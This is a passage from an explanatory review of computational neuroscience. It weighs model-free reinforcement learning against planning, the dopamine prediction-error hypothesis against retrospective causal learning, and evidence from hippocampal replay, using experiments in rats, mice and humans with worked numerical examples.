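| Unrestricted recurrent network | No fixed form | 68.3% |

The first replacement barely helped. The network could have learned almost any rule, but it learned one very close to Q-learning's. The problem was therefore the assumption that one number per option can hold everything a person uses from the past, rather than the equation.

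The model with a separate memory predicted choices as well as the unrestricted network did. Some parts of its memory tracked the last few rewards, while others tracked the whole history and could reflect whether rewards were generally high or low. The memory influenced choices indirectly, by changing how much value the model gave to the latest reward, so the same 60 points could count for more at one time than at another. Eckstein and colleagues also gave the model a separate memory of past actions, which helped it reproduce people's long runs on one option and their habit of trying all four in turn.

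A running average of past rewards fails to predict how people respond to rising or falling payouts. Suppose one option paid 40 points and then 60, while another paid 80 and then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a step size of 0.5, the first option ends at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so a Q-learner prefers the one whose payout has fallen. By contrast, people who had chosen the same option twice were more likely to choose it again if the reward had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue.

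*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* supports part of this. It examined computer-generated programs that predict human choices in a task of the same kind. A program that overwrote the chosen option's value with the latest reward could replace one that adjusted the value gradually.

These results are evidence against a single running average, but not against values in general, because Eckstein and colleagues' best model still gives each option a value before it chooses. With only four options, people may also do most of the task using working memory and rely little on a slower process. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one model to everyone, so some of its advantage could come from distinguishing different kinds of people, although their additional checks suggest that this doesn't explain the main result.

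### Model-free choice or planned sequences

Some evidence still favours model-free learning. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (Morris and Cushman, 2019) tested this account against one proposed by Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine. In their account, people plan a whole sequence of actions and then carry it out without checking each step, much as someone decides to tie a shoe and doesn't think about each loop.

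In the two-step task, a participant might decide on "circle, then the left-hand symbol" before seeing the coloured screen. Suppose a rare transition takes her to the blue screen, where she picks the left-hand symbol and wins. The picture of the coin looks the same whichever screen she wins it on, so if she ignores the screen, she learns only that her sequence led to a coin, and she repeats it. She appears to be model-free, even though she chose the sequence by predicting its outcome.

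Morris and Cushman changed the payouts to points between −5 and 5. A participant who treated each result as a separate destination would now have to keep track of eleven destinations and 44 probabilities. Treating each of the four second-stage symbols as leading to its own destination, whose worth drifts, is much easier. A planner who does this and earns 4 points on the blue screen raises the worth she assigns to the destination her chosen symbol led to. Her best way back there starts with the square, even if she plans in sequences, so she should no longer tend to repeat the circle.

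In two experiments by Morris and Cushman, people tended to repeat first choices that had led to high rewards. They also showed signs of selecting whole sequences of actions. Morris and Cushman conclude that people use both planned sequences and model-free choice, which relies on stored action values, and that planned sequences alone can't account for the evidence of model-free choice.

This counts against the view that people only plan and repeat past choices, since repetition alone would not make a choice more likely after a high reward than after a low one. The evidence for slow value learning is weaker. Morris and Cushman define a model-free method as one that doesn't use knowledge of where actions lead. Someone who remembers "I picked the circle last time and did well" fits this definition without averaging any rewards. A planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could also show an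 effect of reward, as Feher da Silva and Hare found. The new payouts also help only if people think about them as intended. A participant who mentally sorted the points into good and bad results would again be treating the task as having two destinations.

### Do policy gradients avoid values?

Several researchers have suggested replacing action values with policy gradients in models of behaviour. REINFORCE, for instance, stores preferences for actions and selects actions without using stored values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that such methods still need values for learning.

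Their argument starts from the formula that policy gradient methods approximate:

∇J = E[ Q(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s) ]

J is the policy's expected return, and ∇J is the direction to change the policy's parameters to increase J. The action value Q determines how much more or less likely each action should become. REINFORCE replaces Q with the return from a single trip, which is a noisy estimate of Q.

The next reward can't generally replace this estimate. In the rat's maze, the first turn earns nothing in either direction. If REINFORCE used only that reward, every update for that turn would be zero and the rat would never learn which way to go. But in many human experiments, each choice earns its whole reward at once, so the return equals the reward. Fox and Loewenstein think this has made policy gradients look less dependent on values than they are.

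On this view, a Q-learner stores values and works out a policy from them whenever it acts, while REINFORCE stores a policy and works out values whenever it learns, then discards them. REINFORCE isn't obviously simpler, because it has to store a whole trip before it can update anything. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that, whichever algorithm an agent uses, the need for values comes from assuming that it maximises expected return.

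Their claim depends on a generous sense of "value", because an action value is a forecast, while the return from one trip records what happened. They also acknowledge policy gradient methods that use eligibility traces and never represent value directly, although value can be calculated from what these methods store.

The argument doesn't apply to the repetition rule because the rule isn't a policy gradient. If the rat turns left and the cheese makes it sick, REINFORCE weakens the rat's preference for turning left, but the repetition rule strengthens that preference because the rule contains no estimate of success at all.

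For the same reason, it can't increase an agent's return without help. In Miller and colleagues' account, goal-directed control has to judge outcomes. In Collins's account, working memory does so, and its own update rule moves a stored number towards the latest reward:

W(s,a) ← W(s,a) + α [r − W(s,a)]

After a correct response, α is 1, so a single success sets W to 1. W then decays as other trials pass. When each response earns its whole reward immediately, W is mathematically an action value that changes fast and soon fades. Collins distinguishes it from ordinary reinforcement learning because of its limited capacity and rapid forgetting. Her results are good evidence that the slow, lasting part of learning in these tasks doesn't track reward, but the complete model still needs a record of which actions succeeded.

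### Algorithms and mental processes

In *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, Collins and Cockburn (2020) warn against assuming that an algorithm that fits someone's choices corresponds to a single process in the mind. They regard "model-based" and "model-free" as useful descriptions of the information behind a choice. Each combines several operations, and the two share some of them. For example, planners and value learners both have to judge how good an outcome is and turn values into a choice.

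If a drug makes people look less model-based in the two-step task, it could have reduced their memory of where the symbols lead, their ability to search through the possibilities, or their willingness to explore. A lower weight w doesn't distinguish between these effects.

The label "model-free" covers an equally wide range, from artificial networks that learn slowly over millions of trials to people who change their minds after one result. Collins and Cockburn doubt that one dopamine-dependent process could learn at both speeds. They think this process is more likely to be fairly slow and faster learning to depend on memory, even when a model-free algorithm fits the behavior well. A high step size estimated from a short experiment may therefore measure how well someone remembers the last few trials.

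## What dopamine signals teach

Much of the biological evidence for value backups comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain send fibres to many areas, including the striatum, whose dorsolateral part the lesion studies connected with habits. According to the dopamine prediction-error hypothesis, brief changes in these neurons' activity carry the same kind of prediction error that a Q-learner uses to correct its stored values. If this is right, the brain computes the central quantity of a model-free algorithm.

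### Three firing patterns

In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the errors that TD learning would produce. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in these experiments fired more when an unexpected reward arrived or a cue that predicted reward appeared. These neurons did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes the increases as lasting only one or two tenths of a second.

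Suppose a lamp comes on at unpredictable moments and juice worth 10 always follows. Without discounting, the prediction error at each moment is the reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value the monkey expected:

| Moment | Prediction error | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey knows what the lamp means | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| Lamp comes on after learning | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
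| Juice arrives after learning | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to arrive after learning | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | Pause |

After learning, the dopamine neurons stopped firing in response to the juice, so they were not responding to the pleasure of drinking. They also did not fire more when the juice failed to come, as they would have if they responded to any surprise.

The burst at the lamp favours TD learning over an older error-correcting theory that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Their theory treats each trial as a single event, so it can explain why the response to juice fades but not when errors occur within the trial. In TD learning, the lamp produces an error because it suddenly raises the value of the monkey's situation.

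### Creating an error with a laser

These recordings could not show that the bursts cause learning. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) tested this by adding bursts when rats' dopamine neurons would normally be quiet. They gave the neurons a light-sensitive protein so that they could switch the neurons on with a laser through an implanted optical fibre.

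The first test used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound predicts sugar water, and a flashing lamp then accompanies the sound, the rat learns little about the lamp. The prediction-error account explains this easily. The sound already predicts the full value of the sugar water, so the error is zero when the sugar water arrives, and the lamp's value doesn't change.

The rats first learned to go to a port for sugar water when a sound played. For the next four days, the lamp flashed along with the sound. In one group, the laser activated the dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar water arrived. One control group received the laser light but lacked the protein, and another received the stimulation between trials.

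The next day, the lamp flashed alone, with no sugar water. On the first flash, rats that had received stimulation with the sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group. The effect was brief, and the difference between the groups, averaged over three flashes, narrowly missed statistical significance.

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel negative errors. They replaced the sugar water with plain water in one experiment and gave nothing in another. Control rats soon responded less to the sound. Rats that received stimulation when they expected sugar water kept responding more than the controls, and some of the difference remained the next day without stimulation. The stimulated rats' responses still fell below the original level in most measurements, perhaps because the laser did not fully counteract the natural pause in firing.

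The stimulation could have made the sugar water more enjoyable, which would itself have produced a prediction error. To check this, the researchers paired stimulation with one of two flavours that rats liked equally. The rats did not come to prefer that flavour.

So a well-timed burst of dopamine can cause learning, but the blocking experiment doesn't show what the rats learned about the lamp. They could have attached a value to the lamp itself, as in model-free learning, or they could have learned that it came before sugar water, which is the kind of fact a planner stores.

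### From the reward back to the cue

In the maze, each update carried the effect of the cheese back by one choice. If the brain divides the delay between a cue and its reward into short steps, TD learning also predicts that, as learning proceeds, the error will move back through the delay in the same way.

Suppose a delay has an early and a late part, the reward is worth 10, and the step size is 0.5. One-step TD learning produces these errors:

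| Trial | Cue begins | Early in the delay | Late in the delay | Reward arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 6.6 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The largest error starts at the reward and reaches the cue by the seventh trial. A Monte Carlo learner would instead raise the value of every part of the delay to 5 after the first trial, so on the second trial it would have an error of 5 at the cue, 5 at the reward and none in between. The error would shrink at the reward and grow at the cue without passing through the delay.

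For years, researchers saw something more like this second pattern. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* found that the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the cue took weeks of training to grow. Simple TD models can't easily explain this difference in speed.

Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, did find the shift, both in dopamine cell activity and in dopamine release in the ventral (lower) striatum. A preprint of the work, *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning* (Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2020), describes the method. The researchers lengthened the delay between an odour and a drop of water because the fluorescent sensors that track dopamine are too slow to separate events close together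 in time. They then located the signal's peak in each trial for each mouse.

The dopamine peak moved earlier in every mouse that had never done such a task, by about 4 milliseconds per trial, or one second in 250 trials. In experienced mice, it moved faster when an odour that had never predicted anything began to predict water. Licking peaked almost a second after the dopamine did and its timing did not shift, which is evidence against movement having distorted the signal.

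The slow sensors helped because they add up small errors that are spread over time. They might also have created the shift, so Amo and colleagues simulated the sensors' blurring. It enlarged the moving bump in a TD learner but did not produce one in a Monte Carlo learner.

The gradual shift is good evidence that the brain passes value back through time in steps. Earlier failures to find it were much weaker evidence against TD learning, because some versions don't predict a gradual shift. Versions with eligibility traces, for example, can carry much of the value back in one trial.

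### Errors that depend on a model

Brain scans of the striatum also provided some of the first evidence that these errors are not purely model-free. Daw and colleagues used scans from the original two-step task to test whether activity in the ventral striatum followed errors in stored values or errors in a planner's predictions.

When the coloured screen appears, the prediction error can differ depending on whether it is measured from the stored value or the planned one. After the rare win in the earlier example, the circle had a stored value of 0.8 and a planned value of 0.66. If the participant picks the circle again and reaches the pink screen, where the better symbol is worth 0.6, the error is −0.2 from the stored value and −0.06 from the planned one.

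Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum reflected predictions from both the stored values and the planner, though they had expected it to follow only the stored values. The planner's predictions had more influence in people whose choices looked more like planning. The scanner measures blood oxygen, which is an indirect sign of neural activity, and does not measure dopamine. A planner's predictions could also be training the stored values, as in a Dyna agent. But the result is hard to reconcile with a model-free system that learns entirely separately from the planner.

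In *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, Sharpe, Chang and colleagues (2017) went further by using blocking without reward. Rats first learned that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. Then a new cue, C, appeared together with A before X. Because A already predicted X, the rats would normally learn little about C.

When the researchers activated dopamine neurons at the start of X, the rats did learn that C led to X. Once the rats had learned that X predicted food, they looked for food when C appeared, although C had never come before food. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the neurons as one neutral cue ended and the next began, and the rats did not learn the connection between them.

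*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tested whether the stimulation worked like a reward and gave C a value directly, as a defender of the model-free account could object. In each of its three experiments, some with reward and some without, the cues that came before the stimulation became associated with what followed but gained no value of their own. Steinberg and colleagues' result can therefore also be read as the burst teaching rats that the lamp came before sugar water.

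Natural dopamine signals show a similar pattern. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine release in two parts of the striatum while rats learned first about neutral cues and then about reward. In both areas, release followed errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as reward. In a final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, also reflected value that the rats could only have inferred by connecting the two stages of learning.

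The successor representation learns from errors in expected visits, so an error about a neutral event could train it rather than a full model. If a rat expected no visits to X after C and X appears, the error is 1 whether or not X is worth anything. In the experiments with neutral cues, dopamine could therefore be training a successor representation, which supports adjustment to changed rewards without step-by-step planning.

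*Dual credit assignment processes underlie dopamine signals in a complex spatial environment* (2023) reports both kinds of update. Researchers measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens as rats foraged in a maze whose paths and rewards changed. After a reward, the values they inferred from the dopamine signal spread gradually back along the path the rat had taken, as in TD learning. Values also changed in places the rat had not just visited, which suggests that it used knowledge of how places in the maze were connected.

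These values came from a slow rise in dopamine, called a ramp, as a rat ran towards a reward. Ramps are hard to explain with the prediction-error hypothesis. With a reward of 10 and a discount rate of 0.9, the last few positions on a familiar path have values of about 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10. The value rises at each step, but the prediction error stays at zero because the rat expects the rise. A ramp therefore looks more like value than prediction error.

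Mikhael and colleagues argue that dopamine that rises as an animal approaches a reward can still be a prediction error. The animal is uncertain where it is, and its senses keep correcting its estimate as it moves. They calculate that under these conditions even an unbiased learner will keep producing errors that grow as it nears the reward. They also predicted a temporary bump in dopamine under other conditions, which mice in a virtual-reality task then showed.

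Drug studies connect dopamine with planning in people too. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us about the Action of Antidepressants?* describes a study in which Wunderlich and colleagues gave participants L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, before the two-step task. The drug increased planning relative to model-free choice. In a second study, patients with Parkinson's disease planned more when they were on their dopamine medication than when they were off it. If dopamine only trained stored values, raising it should not increase planning. But a drug acts for hours and across many brain areas, so it could have improved memory or made people more willing to exert effort without changing any prediction error.

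### Looking back from a reward

In a rival account, dopamine does not carry a reward prediction error. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong et al., 2022) proposes that an animal learns mainly by looking back. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal searches its memory for cues that preceded the event more often than expected by chance. This may take less work than forming a prediction after every cue, because important events are rarer than cues.

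Suppose a mouse hears 100 tones in a session, each followed by sugar water, and also receives 100 drops at unpredictable times. Looking forward, a tone leads to sugar water 100% of the time. Looking back, only 50% of drops followed a tone. An animal that has learned the backward probability can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

On this account, dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning. Rewards have this status from the start, and a cue gains it when the animal learns that the cue causes reward. Jeong and colleagues call their model ANCCR, for "adjusted net contingency for causal relations". It reproduces many of the classic findings that support prediction errors, so they looked for situations where the two accounts disagree and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice:

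| Situation | TD learning, as they modelled it | Looking back | Dopamine in mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced mice receive sugar water at random times | Response to sugar water declines slightly with experience | Response grows | Grew in every mouse |
| The wait before a random drop is unusually long | Smaller response to the drop | Larger response | Larger |
| The delay after a tone permanently increases from 3 to 9 seconds | Smaller response to the tone | Little change | No significant change |
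| Sugar water stops following the tone | Response to the tone disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted licking |
| Extra sugar water arrives between trials | No change in the response to the tone, if the model covers only the trial itself | Rapid fall | Rapid fall |
| A second cue comes before the first one's sugar water | Dip at the second cue | Weaker but positive response | Weaker but positive |

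The first result is hard for TD learning to explain. A prediction error is the difference between what an animal receives and what it expects, so a reward should produce the largest error when the animal expects nothing. Jeong and colleagues considered whether the mice had to learn that sugar water was good, but the mice licked it eagerly from the first drop.

The effect of the longer delay is also hard to explain with ordinary discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, the value of the tone should fall from 73% of the reward's value to 39%, so the dopamine response to the tone should fall by nearly half. The mice learned the new timing quickly, but their dopamine response to the tone hardly changed.

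Other tests depend more on the details of the TD model. A model that leaves out the time between trials can't explain why extra rewards during that time matter, but a TD model can include it. The prediction of a dip at a second cue assumes that the cue resets the learner's timing, as if the first reward had been omitted. A learner that tracked both expected rewards would not have to treat the first as missing.

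Jeong and colleagues also found that the dopamine response to a tone was close to its peak before mice began licking in anticipation. They argue that dopamine first helps the animal discover the connection between tone and reward, and that the animal learns the timing later. But in the 2017 mouse study, responses to odours developed much more slowly than licking. The order seems to depend on the experiment, so it is poor evidence for either account.

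The gradual shift that Amo and colleagues found favours TD learning. The look-back model does not divide the delay between cue and reward into steps, so it does not explain why the signal would move through that delay.

### The time between trials

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which the look-back model should fail (*Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*). They trained 30 mice to expect water after odour A, which came on 40% of trials and was followed by water 75% of the time. Odour B came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water. The other 40% of trials were blank.

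Some mice then began to receive water on 75% of the blank trials without warning. Others received the same extra water, but always after a third odour, C. A final group continued as before. In both groups with extra water, the chance of water without odour A rose from 0 to 50%, and the share of rewards that followed odour A fell from 100% to 50%. By either measure, odour A should have lost the same amount of significance in the two groups.

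Mice that received the extra water without warning licked less after odour A, while mice that received it after odour C licked as much as before. Dopamine responses to odour A fell sharply in the first group and much less in the second.

TD learning can explain this because it treats the response to a cue as the value just after the cue minus the value just before it. When water may come at any moment, waiting is worth more, so odour A adds less value. When an odour always comes first, the mouse knows that water is still a few seconds away, so waiting is worth less.

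Not every TD model makes this prediction. One that gave the waiting period no value predicted no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicted a fall in both. The best model divided the wait into an early and a late part, with the mouse becoming steadily more confident that it was in the late part. Licking behaviour supported this model, as mice in the group with unannounced water stopped licking after odour B and slowly started again over the next several seconds, as the next trial approached.

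The look-back model predicted nearly the same response in both groups. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the difference between the groups, because the model starts from the share of rewards that follow each cue.

Researchers might be able to make TD learning fit almost any result by choosing the right states. To reduce this freedom, Qian and colleagues used the TD error to train small recurrent networks to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks matched the main results, and those trained with unannounced water learned on their own to distinguish early from late waiting. This makes the TD explanation less arbitrary, although the training method is not biologically realistic.

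Supporters of the look-back account have another explanation. According to *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, mice may treat two odours that lead to the same reward as partly equivalent. If so, every announced reward still follows "an odour that brings water", and this general association protects the response to odour A. Unannounced water weakens both the general association and the one specific to odour A. This is plausible because Qian and colleagues' own networks came to represent odours A and C almost identically. But it adds an assumption to the look-back model, much as the waiting states add one to TD learning.

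*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* raises a separate problem for TD learning. It found that the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. A mouse rewarded every ten minutes would learn about ten times as much from each reward as one rewarded every minute, so both would need about the same total time to learn. This held across a 20-fold difference in the number of rewards. A TD learner with a fixed step size would learn far more from the larger number of trials. Researchers could make the step size depend on the interval, but nothing in TD learning explains why it should, whereas in the look-back account the proportionality follows from Bayes' rule.

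The evidence counts against simple versions of both accounts. TD learning explains the gradual shift and the effect of announcing extra water, but the look-back account better explains the growing response to random sugar water and the effect of spacing rewards.

The TD model that Qian and colleagues prefer is also not purely model-free. It stores values learned from direct experience, but it assigns them to states that depend on learned knowledge of how the task moves from one stage to the next. Qian and colleagues suggest such a model could in principle explain why animals press less when free rewards arrive, a drop that researchers often treat as a sign of goal-directed choice.

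### Errors about actions

Dopamine in another part of the striatum may train habits that contain no values. In Miller and colleagues' repetition rule, the update depends on c − H(s,a), where H(s,a) is the habit's strength and c is 1 for the action taken. This difference is also a prediction error, since it measures how unexpected the animal's own action was. If a mouse's habit of going left at a certain sound has a strength of 0.6, going left produces an error of 0.4 whether or not a reward follows.

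Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a signal like this in the tail (rear end) of the striatum (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). Their mice heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones and went to a port on the left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to rewards, while dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. The tail showed the same response when mice explored an open arena with no task.

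During learning, the movement response shrank as the sound better predicted the mouse's action, even after the researchers controlled for changes in speed and turning. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement produced a larger response in the tail of the striatum, while the ventral striatum's response to the cue shrank. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected had no significant effect in the tail.

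Greenstreet and colleagues then stimulated dopamine release during the task. Stimulation in the tail of the striatum as the mouse acted on a sound biased its later choices, but the same stimulation in the ventral striatum did not. Stimulation in the tail at the time of the outcome also had no effect. Before training some mice, the researchers destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the tail. These mice learned more slowly than the others and never performed as well.

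A signal that merely strengthens whatever a mouse does could still produce the last result, because a mouse that is already learning from reward makes more correct choices than wrong ones, so repetition can strengthen the correct ones further. In the researchers' simulations, action prediction errors alone could not produce successful learning, but they helped when combined with reward prediction errors. This fits the proposals of Miller and colleagues and of Collins, in which one process finds good actions and another repeats them.

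The difference between the two signals also affects how to interpret dopamine experiments. A drug or lesion that disrupts dopamine throughout the striatum could weaken habits by disturbing the record of what the animal has done, even if every action value stays intact.

### What an error reveals about a choice

You can't tell how an animal chooses from a reward prediction error, because agents can use the same error to train different things. A Q-learner uses it to change an action value, and an actor–critic agent uses it to change its tendency to take an action. TD-Gammon also learned its values from prediction errors, but it picked its moves by searching ahead. Someone who saw only the errors during its training would not discover the search.

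In many dopamine experiments, the animal also has no choice to make. In the main tests by Amo, Jeong and Qian and their colleagues, the mouse got water or sugar water whatever it did, and its licking showed what it expected. These experiments can show how mice learn to predict rewards, but not whether a mouse at a fork in a maze would compare stored values or work out where each path leads.

An error can reveal the prediction behind it. Suppose a rat learns that a tone predicts cheese, then eats cheese elsewhere until it wants no more. If the tone still produces a full dopamine burst the first time it sounds afterwards, the brain is using a value stored before the meal. If the burst is gone, the prediction reflects which food is coming and what it is now worth. The same logic applies to the foraging rats, whose dopamine signals changed in parts of the maze they had not revisited.

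Replay after the meal could also have removed the burst, just as it could have made a rat stop pressing a lever. The absence of a burst therefore wouldn't show that the rat used a model when it heard the tone.

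## Brain activity during planning and replay

An animal that plans should have brain activity that represents places it has not reached or events that have not happened yet. Such activity would be strong evidence of planning if it appeared before the choice and predicted which option the animal picked, and if disrupting it changed the animal's choices.

Each of these findings alone has explanations other than planning. A rat at a fork may think of both paths and then choose one out of habit. Brain activity can predict a choice because the animal has already decided and is thinking about where it is going. If an experimenter disturbs a brain area, the animal may choose differently because it has forgotten the maze or stopped paying attention.

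### Sweeps ahead of the rat

The hippocampus, a brain area important for memory, contains neurons called place cells. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one particular place, so researchers who record many of them at once can estimate where a rat is from the firing alone. Sometimes the estimate differs from the rat's actual location. For example, if the cells for the left arm of a maze fire while the rat is standing at the fork, the hippocampus is representing somewhere the rat could go.

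In a 2007 study by Adam Johnson and David Redish, rats running through T-shaped mazes sometimes paused at a junction and looked one way and then the other, a behaviour psychologists call vicarious trial and error. During some of these pauses, the location that the researchers decoded from the rat's place cells swept down one arm and then the other. The decoded location was ahead of the rat more often than behind it, so the rat was probably not just recalling the path it had taken to get there.

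These sweeps are much like what we would expect if the rat were searching through its options, but it could represent both arms without using either sweep to choose. The experiment also did not include a revaluation test, which would show whether the rat's choices depended on a model.

Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, studied when rats pause in a version of the two-step task. Seven rats ran more than 26,000 laps of a maze with two forks, where each option led to a wait of varying length before the food arrived. A mixture of planning and learned action values fit their choices best, with a weight of about 0.65 on planning. Rats paused less at the first fork as they repeated the same choices. At the second fork, they paused more only after an unexpected transition, when a rat following a familiar sequence of turns would have had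 reason to reconsider. This makes it more plausible that rats plan during pauses, although the evidence comes from their movements and choices rather than their brain activity.

In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster found activity that was more closely related to what rats did next. Their rats searched for food in an open arena with 36 wells. One well was "home" for the day, and each rat alternated between finding food at an unpredictable well and returning home. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its location to the home well. These sequences predicted the route it was about to take, even when it had never travelled between those two points.

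A rat that only repeated familiar routes would have no such sequence to recall, so the result shows that the hippocampus can put together a new route to a goal before the journey. It doesn't show that the rat chose its destination by comparing routes. The rat may already have decided to go home, and the sequence may have been how it worked out the way there or merely a reflection of that decision.

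Neuroscientists call these rapid sequences replay, whether or not they update a value. They occur mostly when the animal is still or asleep, in bursts of around a tenth of a second. Johnson and Redish's sweeps, by contrast, occurred during a different brain rhythm that accompanies movement and attention.

### Decoding the next picture in people

Researchers in New York looked for signs of upcoming states in the brain activity of 20 people. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to a pair of body-part pictures, and the other face and tool to a pair of scenes. The participant then chose one of those pictures and might win a dollar. As in Kool and colleagues' spaceship task, the test of planning was whether a win after choosing a face affected the next choice between tools. The participants' choices showed both planning and learning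 from past rewards.

The pictures came from these categories because different patches of the visual system respond to body parts and to scenes. The researchers located these patches in each participant, then checked whether they were active while the participant was still choosing between two faces or two tools. On a quarter of the trials, two grey boxes replaced the second pair of pictures, so seeing a body part or scene couldn't have caused the activity on those trials.

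People whose choices looked more like planning showed more brain activity for the category they were heading towards than for the other category. The correlation was only just statistically significant. It remained when the researchers used only trials on which the participant was heading for the same category as on the previous trial, which makes leftover activity from earlier pictures a less likely explanation.

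The scans also showed that activity in the putamen, a part of the striatum, followed model-free prediction errors, which a planner should not produce. Suppose a participant has a stored value of 0.7 for a tool that leads to the scenes, but has since learned, on trials that began with faces, that the better scene is worth only 0.5. When the scenes appear, a model-free learner has a prediction error of −0.2, while a planner has none because she already valued the tool at 0.5. Putamen activity followed the model-free errors less closely in people whose choices looked more like planning, and in people with more activity for the upcoming pictures (a correlation of −0.73).

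This evidence links thoughts of future states to planning more directly than choices alone could. However, the signal in a brain scan changes too slowly to show whether a thought came just before or just after the choice. The activity could also come from a successor representation, since a participant might have learned to associate each tool with the pictures that follow it, without searching through the possibilities. Nobody disrupted the activity to test whether the choices would change.

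### Silencing the hippocampus

Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017), in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, disturbed activity in the dorsal hippocampus of rats. In their two-step task, a rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port makes the left outcome port available 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The rat then goes to the available outcome port. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these rates swap from time to time.

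The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal (upper) part of the hippocampus. The rats' choices then showed less of the planner's pattern. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* notes that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal brain area above the eyes, also reduced planning. Unlike recordings alone, these experiments show that the areas contribute to planning-like behaviour.

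But muscimol acts for a whole session. It could equally have stopped sweeps at the moment of choice, replay of the last trial while the rats drank, or memory of which port usually leads where. The rats had also practised far more than people do on this task, and by then they might have been using one of the strategies that Akam and colleagues described, such as tracking which outcome port is currently good and following a fixed rule. In that case, the silencing would have disrupted memory or inference rather than planning.

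Other experiments suggest that the hippocampus has a real but limited role. Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues found in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* that silencing the dorsal part changed how rats hesitated at choice points, while silencing the ventral part did not. By contrast, Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with hippocampal damage still responded to devaluation. In a later set of experiments that may explain the discrepancy, silencing the dorsal hippocampus made rats insensitive to devaluation, but only soon after they had learned to press a lever. Rats may need the hippocampus to learn what pressing the lever brings, and may then store that knowledge elsewhere.

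The evidence in people comes from patients with hippocampal damage. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes a study by Vikbladh and colleagues that combined the two-step task with a test of spatial memory. Healthy participants who planned more also relied more on the boundaries of a space to remember where things were, a kind of memory that depends on the hippocampus. This relationship was significantly weaker in the patients, which suggests that planning and this kind of memory use some of the same brain processes. Because the effects of an operation or injury last for years, the study can't show when during a choice the hippocampus is needed.

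*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* reports that patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes looked fewer moves ahead in a board game where the aim is to get four in a row. On the two-step task, they performed like the comparison groups. However, no group showed any sign of planning on that task, so it could not have revealed a planning deficit.

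### Which memory to replay

A rat can replay only a small fraction of what it remembers. In 2018, two researchers at Princeton proposed a rule for which memory it ought to pick. They started from Dyna, in which an agent updates its stored values by replaying single steps, and asked how much extra reward each possible replay would bring:

priority = gain × need

Gain is how much more return the agent would collect on each visit to a state because the replay had changed what it does there. If Q is the action value after the replay, and π is the policy before and after,

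gain = Σ [π_after(a|s) − π_before(a|s)] × Q(s,a)

Need is how often the agent expects to visit a given state, with later visits discounted. A successor representation stores this quantity.

Suppose the rat has learned to go left for cheese worth 10 and knows that going right leads to carrots worth 8. One day it finds that the cheese in room A is worth only 5, and it immediately corrects the value of room A's left exit. But the stored value of turning left at the start is still 10. If the rat now replays that turn, the value falls to 5, and next time the rat will go right and get 8 instead of 5, a gain of 3.

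If the cheese were worth 9, the same replay would correct the value of turning left from 10 to 9, but the rat would still turn left, so the gain would be zero. The gain would also be zero if the cheese had improved to 15. On this account, replay is worth doing only when it changes a choice. Prioritized sweeping instead makes the largest changes in value first, whether or not they affect behaviour.

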